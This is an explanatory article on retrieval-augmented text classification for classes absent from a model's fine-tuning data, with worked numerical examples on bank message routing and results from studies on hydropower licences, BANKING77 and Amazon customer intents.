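# Retrieval-augmented classification of classes absent from a language model's training

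## Why a trained classifier cannot name a class it never saw

Text classification assigns a piece of text to one or more categories, or classes, from a given list. Email providers use it to filter spam, and companies use it to send customer messages to the right team. The usual way to automate it starts with a language model that has learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Engineers then fine-tune the model by training it further on labelled examples of the classes they care about. The result, a trained classifier, works well as long as the list of classes stays the same.

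Lists of classes rarely stay fixed. Companies launch products, and legislators create new kinds of permit. A trained classifier needs labelled examples and another round of training before it can use a new class. Retrieval-augmented classification avoids this retraining by keeping descriptions or examples of the classes in a searchable collection, the class store. For each text, the system looks up the entries that match it best and passes them to a language model, the reader, which picks a label from among them. The reader's weights (the numbers that training sets) stay fixed, so adding a class means adding an entry to the store.

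Suppose a bank uses a trained classifier to sort customer messages, then launches virtual cards and adds the category "virtual card request". A customer writes: "Can I get a card number just for online shopping?" The classifier cannot assign the new category because it was not trained on it. Real classifiers of this kind are similar. Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, released BANKING77, a set of 13,083 customer queries to a bank in 77 classes, some of which partly overlap, such as "reverted top-up" and "failed top-up".

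### One row of weights per class

BERT, the model behind many trained classifiers, turns a text into a list of numbers, 768 of them in its smaller version. To make it a classifier, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) added a single layer on top, a table of weights with one row for each class. The classifier multiplies each of the text's numbers by the matching weight in a row and adds up the products to get that class's score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.

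Suppose the bank's sorter has only three classes and represents each message as two numbers, which are (2, 1) for the virtual card message. All the figures are invented.

| Class | Row of weights | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost card | (1, 0) | 2×1 + 1×0 = 2 | 0.27 |
| Card delivery | (1, 1) | 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 | 0.72 |
| Exchange rate | (−1, 1) | 2×(−1) + 1×1 = −1 | 0.01 |

The classifier assigns the message to "card delivery" with a probability of 72%. It has no output for "virtual card request", so no message can produce that label. The probabilities of the classes it was trained on must add up to one, so a high probability shows only that one of these classes fits better than the others.

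Giving the new class a row before the bank has any examples of it does not help, because training still changes the row. Many classifiers use a separate yes-or-no output for each class, with a sigmoid function that turns each score into a value between 0 and 1. *Flexible Job Classification with Zero-Shot Learning* (Lake, 2022) sets out the standard loss, the quantity that training reduces. For every class that a training text does not belong to, the loss includes the term −log(1 − p), where p is the output for that class. This term shrinks only when p falls. A class with no examples never contributes the opposite term, −log p, so every training text pushes its output towards "no".

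Two training steps are enough to show the effect. The new row starts at (0, 0), which gives every message an output of 0.5. The first training message, about a lost card, has the numbers (1, 2). With a step size of 0.5, training subtracts 0.5 × 0.5 × (1, 2) from the row and leaves (−0.25, −0.5). The second message, about exchange rates, has the numbers (2, 0) and an output of 0.38, and it moves the row to about (−0.63, −0.5). The virtual card message (2, 1) now scores −1.76, and its output has fallen from 0.5 to 0.15. Neither training message was about virtual cards, but they lowered the score because all three are messages to a bank. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the answer is "no", and training on thousands more messages lowers the output further. In *Retrieval-Augmented Classification of Environmental Mitigations in Hydropower Licensing Documents*, Yoon, Ruggles and colleagues (2026)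 fine-tuned BERT with 135 outputs of this type, and it scored zero on the categories without examples.

This calculation doesn't use the names of the classes. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019) observe in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* that conventional classifiers treat labels as index numbers. The row for "lost card" is row 1, and the bank could rename the class "row 1" without changing any prediction. A person could guess from the name "virtual card request" which messages belong in that class, but the trained classifier doesn't take the name as input.

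*Extreme Multi-Label Legal Text Classification* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers on 57,000 European law documents with 4,271 labels, 163 of which never occur in the training portion. It scored each system by how many of its top five labels were right, as a share of the most it could have got right. A recurrent neural network scored 0.799 on frequent labels and 0.040 on the 163 unseen ones. A crude program that assigned a label only when the label's name appeared word for word in the document scored 0.219 and 0.194 respectively. The crude program was far worse overall, but on unseen labels, using the name helped more than training on 45,000 documents.

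### Scoring a class from its words

A model can score a class it never saw if it computes the score from text about the class. Lake did this for job adverts, using 911 occupations from the taxonomy of the job site Indeed. One of his models, a cross-encoder, takes an advert and an occupation's written definition together and returns one score for the pair. It uses a single row of weights for all classes, so it can score any occupation that has a definition. Lake trained it on 2,500 adverts covering about half the occupations, and trained an ordinary classifier on 2,733 adverts covering all of them. He measured how well each model ranked the right adverts first for each occupation, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 478 occupations that the cross-encoder had no examples of, it scored 0.534, against 0.523 for the classifier, which did have examples. The benefit is greatest where labelled data is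 scarce, and with five adverts for every occupation the ordinary classifier scored higher overall, 0.635 to 0.613.

A method that needs less computation compares embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers that stands for the meaning of a word or text. A model learns to produce embeddings from the contexts in which words occur, so texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The standard comparison, according to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), is the cosine, which is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. If the customer's message has the embedding (3, 4) and the phrase "virtual card request" has (4, 3), both have length 5 and the cosine is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. For "lost card" at (5, 0), it is 15 / 25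 = 0.6. *Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (2026) describes picking the label with the highest cosine, which would classify this message correctly without any labelled examples.

In zero-shot prompting, a large language model receives an instruction, the list of classes and the message, and writes out a label. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, established the terminology. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction in ordinary language, a few-shot prompt adds some worked examples, and neither changes the model's weights. "Zero-shot" causes confusion because it has a second meaning. Li and Flanigan point out in *Task Contamination* (2023) that some earlier work used it for predicting classes missing from the training data, whereas most recent work means that the model has had no examples of the task at all.

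Prompting needs no retrieval when the list of classes is short. But if the bank has 77 classes and describes each in 60 words, the prompt for each message includes 4,620 words of descriptions. Retrieving only the five most likely classes cuts this to 300 words.

The retrieval step comes from question answering. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) combined a retriever with a generator. The retriever compared the embedding of a question with those of 21 million Wikipedia passages and returned the closest few. The generator produced an answer from the question and these passages, with each passage weighted by how well it matched the question. If one passage has a weight of 0.7 and makes an answer 90% likely, and another has a weight of 0.3 and makes it 20% likely, the answer's probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

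Lewis and colleagues also showed that the collection could be swapped for a newer one to update the system's knowledge, and they applied the method to classification by treating a label as an answer one token (roughly a word) long. On a test of whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it, their system reached 72.5% accuracy, against 64.0% for the same generator without retrieval. Those three labels were fixed and the passages were evidence about the claim, whereas adding a class requires passages about the classes themselves. Lewis and colleagues also fine-tuned the generator for each task, while a system for new classes leaves the model that reads the passages unchanged. Using an unchanged model became more common once it was clear from chatbots how well large models use material in the prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Gao, Xiong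 and colleagues, 2023) traces this shift.

### Three ways for a class to be absent

A class can be "new" in several ways, and results for one do not carry over to the others.

A class is unseen if it has no labelled examples in the fine-tuning data, even if pretraining covered the concept. Most often pretraining has covered it, as with virtual cards, which many web pages describe. Yin and colleagues tested unseen classes using ten broad topics from Yahoo, such as health and sports. They trained BERT on text and label name together, using examples of only five topics, and it reached 72.6% accuracy on those five and 44.3% on the rest. A simple comparison of word embeddings, with no training on the task, reached 43.3% on the same unseen topics. Fine-tuning on five topics therefore gave almost no advantage on the other five, where BERT's correct answers came from the meaning of the label names.

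A class with only a handful of examples counts as a seen class, and a trained classifier can learn it to some extent. On BANKING77, Casanueva and colleagues measured 83.4% accuracy for a fine-tuned BERT with ten examples per class, 90.0% with thirty and 93.7% with the full data. That test favours the method a little, because every class had equally few examples. Judging by the sums above, a bank with ten messages about virtual cards and five hundred about lost cards has a harder problem, because most training steps still push the new row towards "no".

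The hardest case is a concept entirely new to the model, such as an internal procedure the bank devised last week and gave a made-up name. The model then has only the written description to go on. There is less direct evidence for this case. For models that match images to text, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports markedly lower accuracy on concepts absent from the pretraining data than on those present in it. For text, Li and Flanigan compared twelve language models on datasets released before and after each model's training data was collected. On classification tasks that could not have leaked into that data, the models rarely did significantly better than always guessing the most common label. The models they tested are from 2023 or earlier and current ones are far stronger, so the size of the gap is out of date.

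Success with familiar classes is weak evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar ones, because it may label familiar classes correctly without using their definitions. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave a language model with seven billion parameters a list of protest types in which each label had another label's definition. The model followed the supplied definition for 10.8% of news reports and the label's original meaning for 55.8%. With 49 categories of party policy, the figures were 3.2% and 30.3%. The experiment does not prove that models would fail on a made-up label, which has no earlier meaning to compete with its definition.

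Most published tests concern the first situation, with classes such as "sports", "joy" or "water supply". In *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) say they study "semantically meaningful labels". Their results are a fair guide for the bank's virtual cards but a poor one for its made-up procedure.

### Precision, recall and two kinds of F1

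Precision is the share of messages given a label that belong to that class. Recall is the share of messages in a class that are given its label. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is low if either is low. If a classifier labels 20 messages "virtual card request", 8 of them correctly, and misses 2 other messages that belong to the class, precision is 8/20 = 0.4, recall is 8/10 = 0.8 and F1 is 0.53.

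Micro F1 pools all the decisions into one score, so common classes dominate. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Suppose the bank tests on 90 messages about lost cards and 10 about virtual cards. The old classifier labels all 100 "lost card". A second system, which can use the new label, gets 8 of the 10 virtual-card messages right but also gives that label to 12 of the lost-card messages.

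| System | F1, lost card | F1, virtual card | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Second system | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

The old classifier has the higher micro F1, although it can never recognise a virtual card request. The second system has a much higher macro F1. A bank that cares about the total number of misrouted messages would look at micro F1, while one that has just launched virtual cards would look at macro F1.

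Macro F1 can also mislead. If it averages over every class on the list, a class with no messages in the test set counts as zero however good the system is. Only 53 of Yoon and colleagues' 135 categories occur in their test documents, so macro F1 over all 135 cannot exceed about 0.39.

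## How retrieval supplies a new class, from input to label

A retrieval-augmented classifier does some of its work once, when staff write the class store, and the rest each time a message arrives. The preparation has two steps:

1. Write an entry for each class, with its name and a description.
2. Compute an embedding of each entry and save it.

Five more steps run for every message. The number k, which the operator sets, is how many classes the reader gets to see.

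3. Compute the message's embedding with the same model.
4. Compute the cosine between the message's embedding and each saved one, and keep the k classes with the highest values.
5. Write a prompt that contains an instruction, the names and descriptions of those k classes, and the message.
6. Run the reader on the prompt and read out a label.
7. Check that the label is one of the k candidates.

Suppose the bank's store has five classes and k is 3. On the day the bank launches virtual cards, an employee adds a sixth entry: "Virtual card request: the customer wants a card that exists only as a number, usually to pay online. Requests for a plastic card belong under 'order a card'." A customer then asks, "Can I get a card number just for online shopping?" The table gives invented figures for the similarity between this message and each class.

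| Class | Similarity | Rank before the new entry | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual card request | 0.74 | none | 1 |
| Order a card | 0.58 | 1 | 2 |
| Declined payment | 0.49 | 2 | 3 |
| Card delivery | 0.45 | 3 | 4 |
| Lost card | 0.41 | 4 | 5 |
| Exchange rate | 0.12 | 5 | 6 |

Without the new entry, the reader's candidates are "order a card", "declined payment" and "card delivery". The best of these is "order a card", which sends the customer to the team that posts plastic cards. Adding the entry puts "virtual card request" first, so the reader can pick it. That label passes the check in step 7 because it is one of the three candidates.

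The employee added one entry and the system computed one embedding. The weights of the retriever and the reader did not change. The other five similarities stayed the same because each depends only on the message and one entry. The new entry pushed "card delivery" out of the top three, which does no harm here. However, a message about delivery for which "card delivery" used to rank third could now become a retrieval miss.

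The hydropower system that Yoon and colleagues built follows the same steps on a larger scale. They embedded the definitions of all 135 categories once and saved them in an index, a data structure for fast similarity search. For each paragraph of a licence, the system retrieves 25 definitions. A reader with 20 billion parameters then reasons step by step about whether the paragraph imposes an environmental obligation and, if so, which of the 25 categories apply. Only 753 of the 5,860 test paragraphs belonged to any category, so the system saves computation by dropping paragraphs whose highest similarity to any definition is below 0.46 before they reach the reader.

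Because the first two steps run only once, it can be worth using an expensive model for them. Wu and colleagues spent $3.40 having GPT-5.6 Sol, a large OpenAI model, write the entries for BANKING77. A model with four billion parameters then classified messages for about 6 cents per thousand, compared with $4.11 per thousand when GPT-5.6 Sol classified every message itself. The savings covered the cost of writing the entries after about 840 messages, but the smaller model was less accurate, at 77.5% against 86.0%.

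Besides a description, each of Wu and colleagues' entries has a list of keywords, which helps the retriever find the class and is not passed to the reader. The entries also include boundary rules, which are sentences for telling two similar classes apart. Wu and colleagues leave these rules out of the embeddings because they can attract the wrong messages. For example, the second sentence of the bank's new entry mentions plastic cards, so embedding it would pull messages about plastic cards towards the virtual card class.

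A new class may also need more than one entry, because it may need boundary rules. Each rule covers a pair of classes, and 77 classes form 2,926 pairs. A 78th class adds 77 more, although the classes in most pairs are too different to need a rule.

### Descriptions, labelled examples or background text

A class description can be used from the class's first day, because someone can write it before any customer has sent a message. The store can also hold labeled past messages. The retriever then finds those closest to the new message, and the reader receives them, with their labels, in the prompt.

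Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, tested this on BANKING77 with a retriever and readers that they did not fine-tune. They stored ten labelled messages per class and put the 20 closest in each prompt. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 reader reached 90.6% accuracy. DeBERTa, a model similar to BERT, reached 88.4% after fine-tuning on the stored messages. Copying the label of the closest message, with no reader, gave 85.4%. With five stored messages per class, the figures were 87.6%, 81.5% and 78.4% in the same order, so the reader's advantage over the fine-tuned model was larger when there were fewer examples.

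The order of the examples in the prompt also mattered. A model with 13 billion parameters scored 85.7% when the closest example came last, next to the new message, and 73.6% when it came first. The gap was under three points for a model with 65 billion parameters.

An unseen class can have examples in the store, but if it has none, it cannot appear among the candidates. On launch day, for instance, the bank has no messages about virtual cards. Staff could write a few themselves, which takes about as much effort as writing a description.

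Examples are also a poor way to represent a class whose members have little in common. Milios and colleagues ran the same method on online comments labelled by emotion, including "neutral". In one test, "neutral" was among the three classes with the most retrieved examples for only 9% of the 1,605 neutral comments.

Examples are especially useful for the hardest kind of new class, the internal procedure with a made-up name, because the reader can learn something about the class from the examples alone. When Milios and colleagues replaced the class names with "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on, accuracy fell, but it still rose as they added examples to the prompt. Pairing the examples with the wrong labels also lowered accuracy, so the reader was not simply using the prompt as a list of likely answers.

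Wu and colleagues gave two small reader models either 15 retrieved descriptions or examples retrieved from the 10,003 training messages of BANKING77. Qwen3.5-4B scored 77.1% with descriptions and 75.3% with examples, while Ministral-3-3B scored 67.8% with descriptions and 70.3% with examples. Neither kind of material was clearly better, even though the examples were drawn from about 130 messages per class, which a new class would not have.

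A prompt can contain both retrieved definitions and annotated examples. When Yoon and colleagues added five annotated paragraphs to the retrieved definitions, micro F1 rose from 0.350 to 0.416. Five paragraphs cannot illustrate 135 categories, so the gain probably came from showing the model what counts as an obligation and what a correct answer looks like.

The system can also look up background text about the subject of the message and represent each class by its name alone. The best-known method of this type is QZero, which *Retrieval Augmented Zero-Shot Text Classification* (Abdullahi, Singh and Eickhoff, 2024) introduced for embedding models. It is meant for texts that only hint at their topic, such as a headline about Sam Altman discussing a collaboration with Anthropic. The right class is "technology", but the headline contains no word about technology, so a model that does not recognise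 the names has little evidence for that class.

QZero searches 5.85 million Wikipedia articles for the 50 that best match the text and collects the categories listed at the bottom of each. It embeds these categories in place of the original text and picks the class whose name has the highest cosine similarity to them, without using a reader model.

QZero helped weak models most. Word2Vec, an early model that gives every word one fixed vector, went from 4.4% to 42.6% accuracy at sorting recipes into 20 cuisines. On news headlines it rose from 46.4% to 59.4%, while OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the strongest model tested, reached 55.8% on the original headlines. QZero also improved the strong model by up to 6.6 points on headlines, but lowered its accuracy by at least nine points on recipes and about 3.5 on Yahoo questions. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that strong models have already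 learned the information in the categories, so the categories are redundant or contradict what the models have learned. Discarding the original text probably hurts as well, because a strong model could have used details that the categories leave out.

QZero would do little for the bank. Wikipedia can explain the words in a customer's message, but it has no article about a procedure the bank devised last week, so the classifier would still have only the name of the class.

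Embedding models have improved since then, and direct comparison with a short description now works fairly well. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) tested 38 models on 22 datasets with no retrieval and no labelled examples, writing each class as a short sentence. The best embedding model had an average macro F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.67 for the best large language model, which has 12 billion parameters, and 0.72 for the best reranker, which works like Lake's cross-encoder. No model tested was larger than 12 billion parameters, so these figures understate what current language models can do.

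Abdullahi and colleagues left retrieval with text-generating models to future work, and later systems have tried it. *KG-HTC*, a 2025 method for classes arranged in a hierarchy, looks up the parts of a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts or concepts) that relate to the input and gives them to a language model as context. *Knowledge Graph-Enhanced Zero-Shot Topic Classification* (2026) reviews this line of work and notes that most of the methods still depend on an outside knowledge base or labelled training data. Neither is likely to exist for a new class at a bank.

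### Reading out the label

In step 6 the reader can write its answer as text, but the text may not be a valid label. Abdullahi and colleagues give the example of a model that has to choose between Chinese and Mexican cuisine and answers "Italian". At the bank, the reader might write "virtual card" instead of "virtual card request", or invent a class such as "online shopping". A program that forwards messages by label would fail on either answer. The reader might also name a class that exists in the store but was not among the candidates.

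The check in step 7 catches all of these by comparing the answer with the list of candidates. The system then needs a rule for answers that fail, such as running the reader again or passing the message to a person. Milios and colleagues instead embedded the answer and took the closest class name, which would turn "virtual card" into "virtual card request". They found that few answers were off the list, and fewer still when the prompt contained more examples. However, the closest class name can be the wrong one. "New card for the internet" might be matched to "order a card", and the log would show a valid label with no sign of the error.

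The alternative is to score every candidate label and take the highest, so that no invalid answer can occur. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. To score a label, the system appends it to the prompt and reads off the probability of each of its tokens in turn. If label y has n tokens, t₁ to tₙ, its score is

score(y) = exp( [log P(t₁) + log P(t₂) + … + log P(tₙ)] / n )

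where each P is the probability of that token given the prompt and the label's earlier tokens. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *REIC*, used this formula to sort customer-service queries at Amazon, where an invented label would break the routing. They fine-tuned their reader, but the formula works the same way with a fixed one.

Dividing by n corrects for length, because a label's probability is the product of its token probabilities and each extra token makes that product smaller. The table shows the effect with invented figures.

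| Label | Token probabilities | Product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| virtual card request | 0.40, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| card delivery | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The product of the token probabilities is higher for "card delivery" only because that label is shorter. The longer label's tokens are at least as probable at every position, and the averaged score ranks the longer label first.

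Averaging also introduces a bias, because it favors labels whose later tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, give the example of "Business & Finance". Once a model has produced "Business &", the word "Finance" is almost certain. If the three token probabilities are 0.20, 0.99 and 0.99, their geometric mean is 0.58. That beats a one-token label such as "Sports" with a probability of 0.50, although the model assigns "Sports" more than twice the probability of "Business & Finance".

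The remedy is to divide each label's score by the score it gets with a meaningless input, such as "N/A" or an empty string. A label that scores well whatever the input then loses its advantage. On BANKING77, with five random examples in the prompt, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had a macro F1 of 37.8 out of 100 with the plain product, 36.3 with averaging and 59.5 with the correction. Letting the model generate freely and matching its output to the closest label gave 47.5.

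Those prompts did not list the possible labels, and five examples can show at most five of the 77 classes. A retrieval prompt names every candidate, so it is closer to the prompts for a news dataset in the same study, whose examples covered all four classes. On that dataset, the correction lowered macro F1 to 78.0, from 85.3 with averaging. An operator should test the correction on the bank's own messages before using it.

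Numbering the candidate classes avoids the length problem. Aarab presented the classes as a multiple-choice question and picked the option with the highest next-token probability, so every answer was the same length.

Scoring requires running the reader on k versions of the prompt, one per label, though Zhang and colleagues did this in a single batch. Milios and colleagues chose free generation to avoid the extra computation. Scoring also requires access to token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. It always returns one of the candidates, even when none of them fits.

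### Why accuracy is a product of two numbers

Suppose every message has exactly one correct class and the reader can answer only with a candidate. The correct class is either among the candidates or missing. If it is missing, the answer is certainly wrong. The system is therefore right only when the retriever includes the correct class and the reader then picks it. The share of messages for which the first happens is recall at k, so

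accuracy = recall at k × probability of choosing correctly when the class is present.

If the retriever includes the right class for 900 of 1,000 messages and the reader picks it in 87% of those 900, accuracy is 0.90 × 0.87 = 0.783. Of the 217 errors, 100 are retrieval misses and 117 are wrong choices by the reader. A perfect reader would remove only the wrong choices, so accuracy cannot exceed recall at k, which is 0.90 here. *From Confusion to Clarity* (Gupta, Giri and Talur, 2026) divides errors in this way, and its figures for one product catalogue give an accuracy of 0.86 × 0.845, or about 73%.

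Raising k cannot lower the first factor, because the ten closest classes include the five closest, but it tends to lower the second. The following figures, again invented, are for 1,000 messages.

| k | Class among the candidates | Reader correct | Recall at k | Correct when present | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 800 | 736 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.736 |
| 5 | 900 | 783 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.783 |
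| 10 | 960 | 797 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.797 |
| 25 | 990 | 762 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.762 |

Accuracy is the product of recall and the reader's success rate, and it peaks at k = 10. Raising k from 10 to 25 multiplies recall by 1.03 but the success rate by 0.93, so accuracy falls. A larger k improves accuracy only when recall grows by a larger factor than the success rate shrinks.

The success rate can fall because extra candidates lead the reader to wrong answers, or because the rate now includes harder messages. Between k = 10 and k = 25 the reader gets 35 fewer messages right, so the extra candidates must have turned at least 35 correct answers into wrong ones. Between k = 5 and k = 10 the rate also drops, from 0.87 to 0.83, but the reader may not have lost any correct answers. It could have kept all 783 and added 14 of the 60 messages whose correct class first appears among the candidates at k =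 10. Those 60 are likely to be hard, because their correct class ranked sixth or lower. A falling success rate is therefore not enough to show that extra candidates cause errors, and the operator has to compare the reader's answers on the same messages at both values of k.

The identity holds only when both conditions are met. If the system matches free-form answers against the whole store instead of the candidates, the reader can occasionally name the right class after a retrieval miss, and accuracy comes out slightly higher than the product. If a text can belong to several classes, an answer can be partly correct. For example, the retriever may find two of three correct categories, and the reader may add a wrong one. Studies of such tasks therefore report recall and F1 over individual labels. In Yoon and colleagues' data, 19.4% of the paragraphs with any category have more than one.

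## Measured results on classes with no training examples

In their hydropower study, Yoon and colleagues run a trained classifier and a retrieval system on the same documents and report separate scores for unseen classes. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees more than 2,000 hydropower sites, and its licences require operators to protect the environment, for example by letting fish pass or monitoring water quality. A licence often exceeds 15,000 words, and a trained annotator needs over three hours to list its obligations. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory sort these obligations into 135 categories.

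Yoon and colleagues trained on documents from 2014 to 2016 and tested on 21 documents from 2017, which contain 5,860 paragraphs. About 40 of the categories have no training examples (40 in the paper's text, 41 in a table), and another 26 have between one and five.

### Three systems on the same paragraphs

Each system first detects whether a paragraph imposes an obligation and then assigns categories. The BERT system uses one fine-tuned copy of BERT to detect obligations and another to assign every category whose output exceeds 0.5. In the retrieval system, the reader does both steps, with 25 definitions and five annotated paragraphs in its prompt. In the hybrid, the BERT detector selects the paragraphs, and the reader classifies them with the 25 definitions in its prompt.

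The table gives macro F1 for groups of categories, counting only those that occur in the test documents.

| Training examples | Categories in the test | BERT | Retrieval | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.000 | 0.556 | 0.619 |
| 1 to 5 | 6 | 0.000 | 0.277 | 0.342 |
| 6 to 20 | 12 | 0.202 | 0.239 | 0.255 |
| More than 20 | 33 | 0.448 | 0.400 | 0.457 |

Retrieval scored higher than BERT on categories with up to 20 training examples and lower on the rest. Over the whole test, BERT had a higher micro F1 than retrieval, 0.477 against 0.416, because of the common categories. The hybrid reached 0.524. F1 averaged over the 53 categories that occur in the test was about 0.36 for retrieval, 0.33 for BERT and 0.41 for the hybrid. Roughly half of the hybrid's lead over BERT on that average comes from the six categories with one to five training examples, and less than a third comes from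 the two unseen categories.

The hybrid and the retrieval system differ in how they choose paragraphs, so the rise in micro F1 from 0.416 to 0.524 comes from better detection. A fine-tuned model suits detection because the question is whether a paragraph contains an obligation, whatever its category, so examples from old categories also help with new ones. The BERT detector found 693 of the 753 paragraphs with an obligation but also let through 406 without one. These false alarms lower the classification score considerably. When Yoon and colleagues gave the BERT classifier only the 753 correct paragraphs, its micro F1 was 0.660 instead of 0.477. They then retrained the detector on 300 synthetic paragraphs that resemble obligations but impose none. False alarms fell, but the detector missed 161 obligations instead of 60, and the hybrid's micro F1 stayed at 0.524. They kept the original detector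 because missing an obligation is worse for a regulator than checking an extra paragraph.

Yoon and colleagues also tried to teach BERT the unseen categories by adding the descriptions of all 135 categories to the training data as if they were labelled paragraphs. On the 753 correct paragraphs, micro F1 fell from 0.660 to 0.651, and F1 on the unseen categories stayed at zero. The drop is too small to show that the descriptions did harm, but they clearly did not help. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the descriptions acted as noise. Another likely reason is that one description per category cannot outweigh all the training texts that push the model's output for that category towards "no". Definitions did help when they were in the reader's prompt, so the information was useful, but fine-tuning was a poor way to deliver it.

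Yoon and colleagues say that BERT scores zero on both the unseen and the rare categories "by construction", since it cannot predict labels it has never seen. That reason doesn't apply to the six rare categories, because nothing in BERT's design stops it from predicting a category with three training examples. Its zero on these categories is an experimental result for one training set-up and one cut-off. A lower cut-off, or a loss that gives rare categories more weight, might have raised the score. Because these six categories supply so much of the hybrid's lead, a higher BERT score on them would shrink that lead.

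### How much two categories can show

The 0.556 and 0.619 on unseen categories are each an average of two numbers. Yoon and colleagues do not report how many paragraphs belong to the two categories, but a handful would be enough to produce these scores. If a system assigns a category correctly c times and makes e errors, counting both wrong assignments and omissions, then

F1 = 2c / (2c + e).

The whole difference between the retrieval system and the hybrid on unseen categories could come from two false alarms. For example, the retrieval system might be right once and make one error in one category, for an F1 of 2/3, and be right twice and make five errors in the other, for an F1 of 4/9. Its average would be 0.556. If the hybrid made two fewer errors in the second category, F1 there would rise to 4/7 and the average to 0.619. Other counts would also fit.

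The same table gives the retrieval system an average of 0.36 over all 53 categories, which is a better guide than 0.556 to how it would handle a new category. Its reader was not fine-tuned on licences, so every category is new to it, apart from any that the five annotated paragraphs illustrate. Its results on the 33 common categories are therefore as relevant to a newly added category as its results on the two that BERT never saw, and there are many more of them. This reasoning does not apply to the hybrid, because its detector learned from paragraphs in seen categories and could miss an unfamiliar kind of obligation. It found 92% of obligations overall, but Yoon and colleagues do not break that figure down by category.

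They also do not report recall at k, so it is unclear how many errors are retrieval misses and how many are wrong choices among the retrieved definitions. If the right definition is almost always among the 25 of 135 in the prompt, a better reader model would help. If it is often missing, better definitions or a higher k would help.

In other studies, recall on new classes ranges from very low to very high. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) fine-tuned retrievers to match items to international accounting regulations and tested them on 192 seen and 25 unseen regulations. One retriever ranked the right regulation in its top 15 for 32% of the unseen cases after training on 1,616 pairs labelled by people, and for 48% after training on 4,930 pairs on which three language models agreed. These percentages match 8 and 12 out of 25, and their confidence intervals overlap, so the choice of training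 labels may not matter. In both cases, a classifier choosing from those 15 regulations would be right on less than half of the unseen cases.

Wu and colleagues reported that their retriever, which they did not fine-tune, had the right class among its top 15 for 97.2% of BANKING77 messages. The system had no labelled examples, so all 77 classes were unseen. The four-billion-parameter reader was right on 77.1% of messages, so retrieval misses explain fewer than 3 of the 23 points of error. In nearly all the other errors, the reader had been given the correct description.

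The hydropower study also lacks a run in which the reader is given all 135 definitions. At 60 words each they would total 8,100 words, which fits in a single prompt for current models. The results therefore show that definitions help on categories BERT cannot predict, but not that retrieving a subset is better than listing everything. Wu and colleagues did make this kind of comparison. With descriptions of all 77 banking classes, the small reader scored 73.0%, four points less than with the 15 retrieved ones. A reader with three billion parameters scored 65.9% with all 77 and 67.8% with 15. The prompt with all classes followed another published method, so the wording of the descriptions may explain part of the gap. Still, retrieval did not lower the scores there, and it cut the average prompt across three datasets from about 2,700 tokens to 1,000.

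### Fine-tuning the reader

Keeping the reader's weights fixed worsens results on seen classes. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the models in 24 published papers with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option without any training on the task. Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had been trained on the paper's own labels. In 13 cases, Šuppa and Kopčan also fine-tuned an open model with 27 billion parameters on 500 labelled examples, which closed a median of 97% of the gap between Jev and the published methods. Fine-tuned encoders such as RoBERTa closed 59%.

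Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a reader to work with retrieved examples, then measured how well it did on classes outside its training data. Their system, REIC, retrieves customer messages with their labels, which Amazon calls intents. The reader, a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, scores each intent that appears among the retrieved messages.

The test used two lines of Amazon's business. One covers third-party orders and customer accounts and has about 70 intents in the training data, while the other covers Amazon's own devices and digital products and has more than 800. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the reader on 17,458 messages about third-party orders and tested it on both lines. They compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model from 2024 that they did not fine-tune. The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment in which they trained the reader on both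 lines.

| Reader | Accuracy, third-party orders | Accuracy, devices and digital |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, no examples | 0.250 | 0.170 |
| Claude, 20 fixed examples | 0.289 | 0.308 |
| Claude, retrieved examples | 0.438 | 0.389 |
| Mistral fine-tuned on third-party orders, retrieved examples | 0.538 | 0.283 |
| Mistral fine-tuned on both lines, retrieved examples | 0.545 | 0.573 |

With the same retrieved material, the fine-tuned reader beat Claude by 10 points on the line it was trained on and lost by almost 11 on the unseen line. Zhang and colleagues write that REIC still outperforms Claude with 20 fixed examples, which is true of both lines combined (0.364 to 0.302) but not of the unseen line, where Claude led 0.308 to 0.283.

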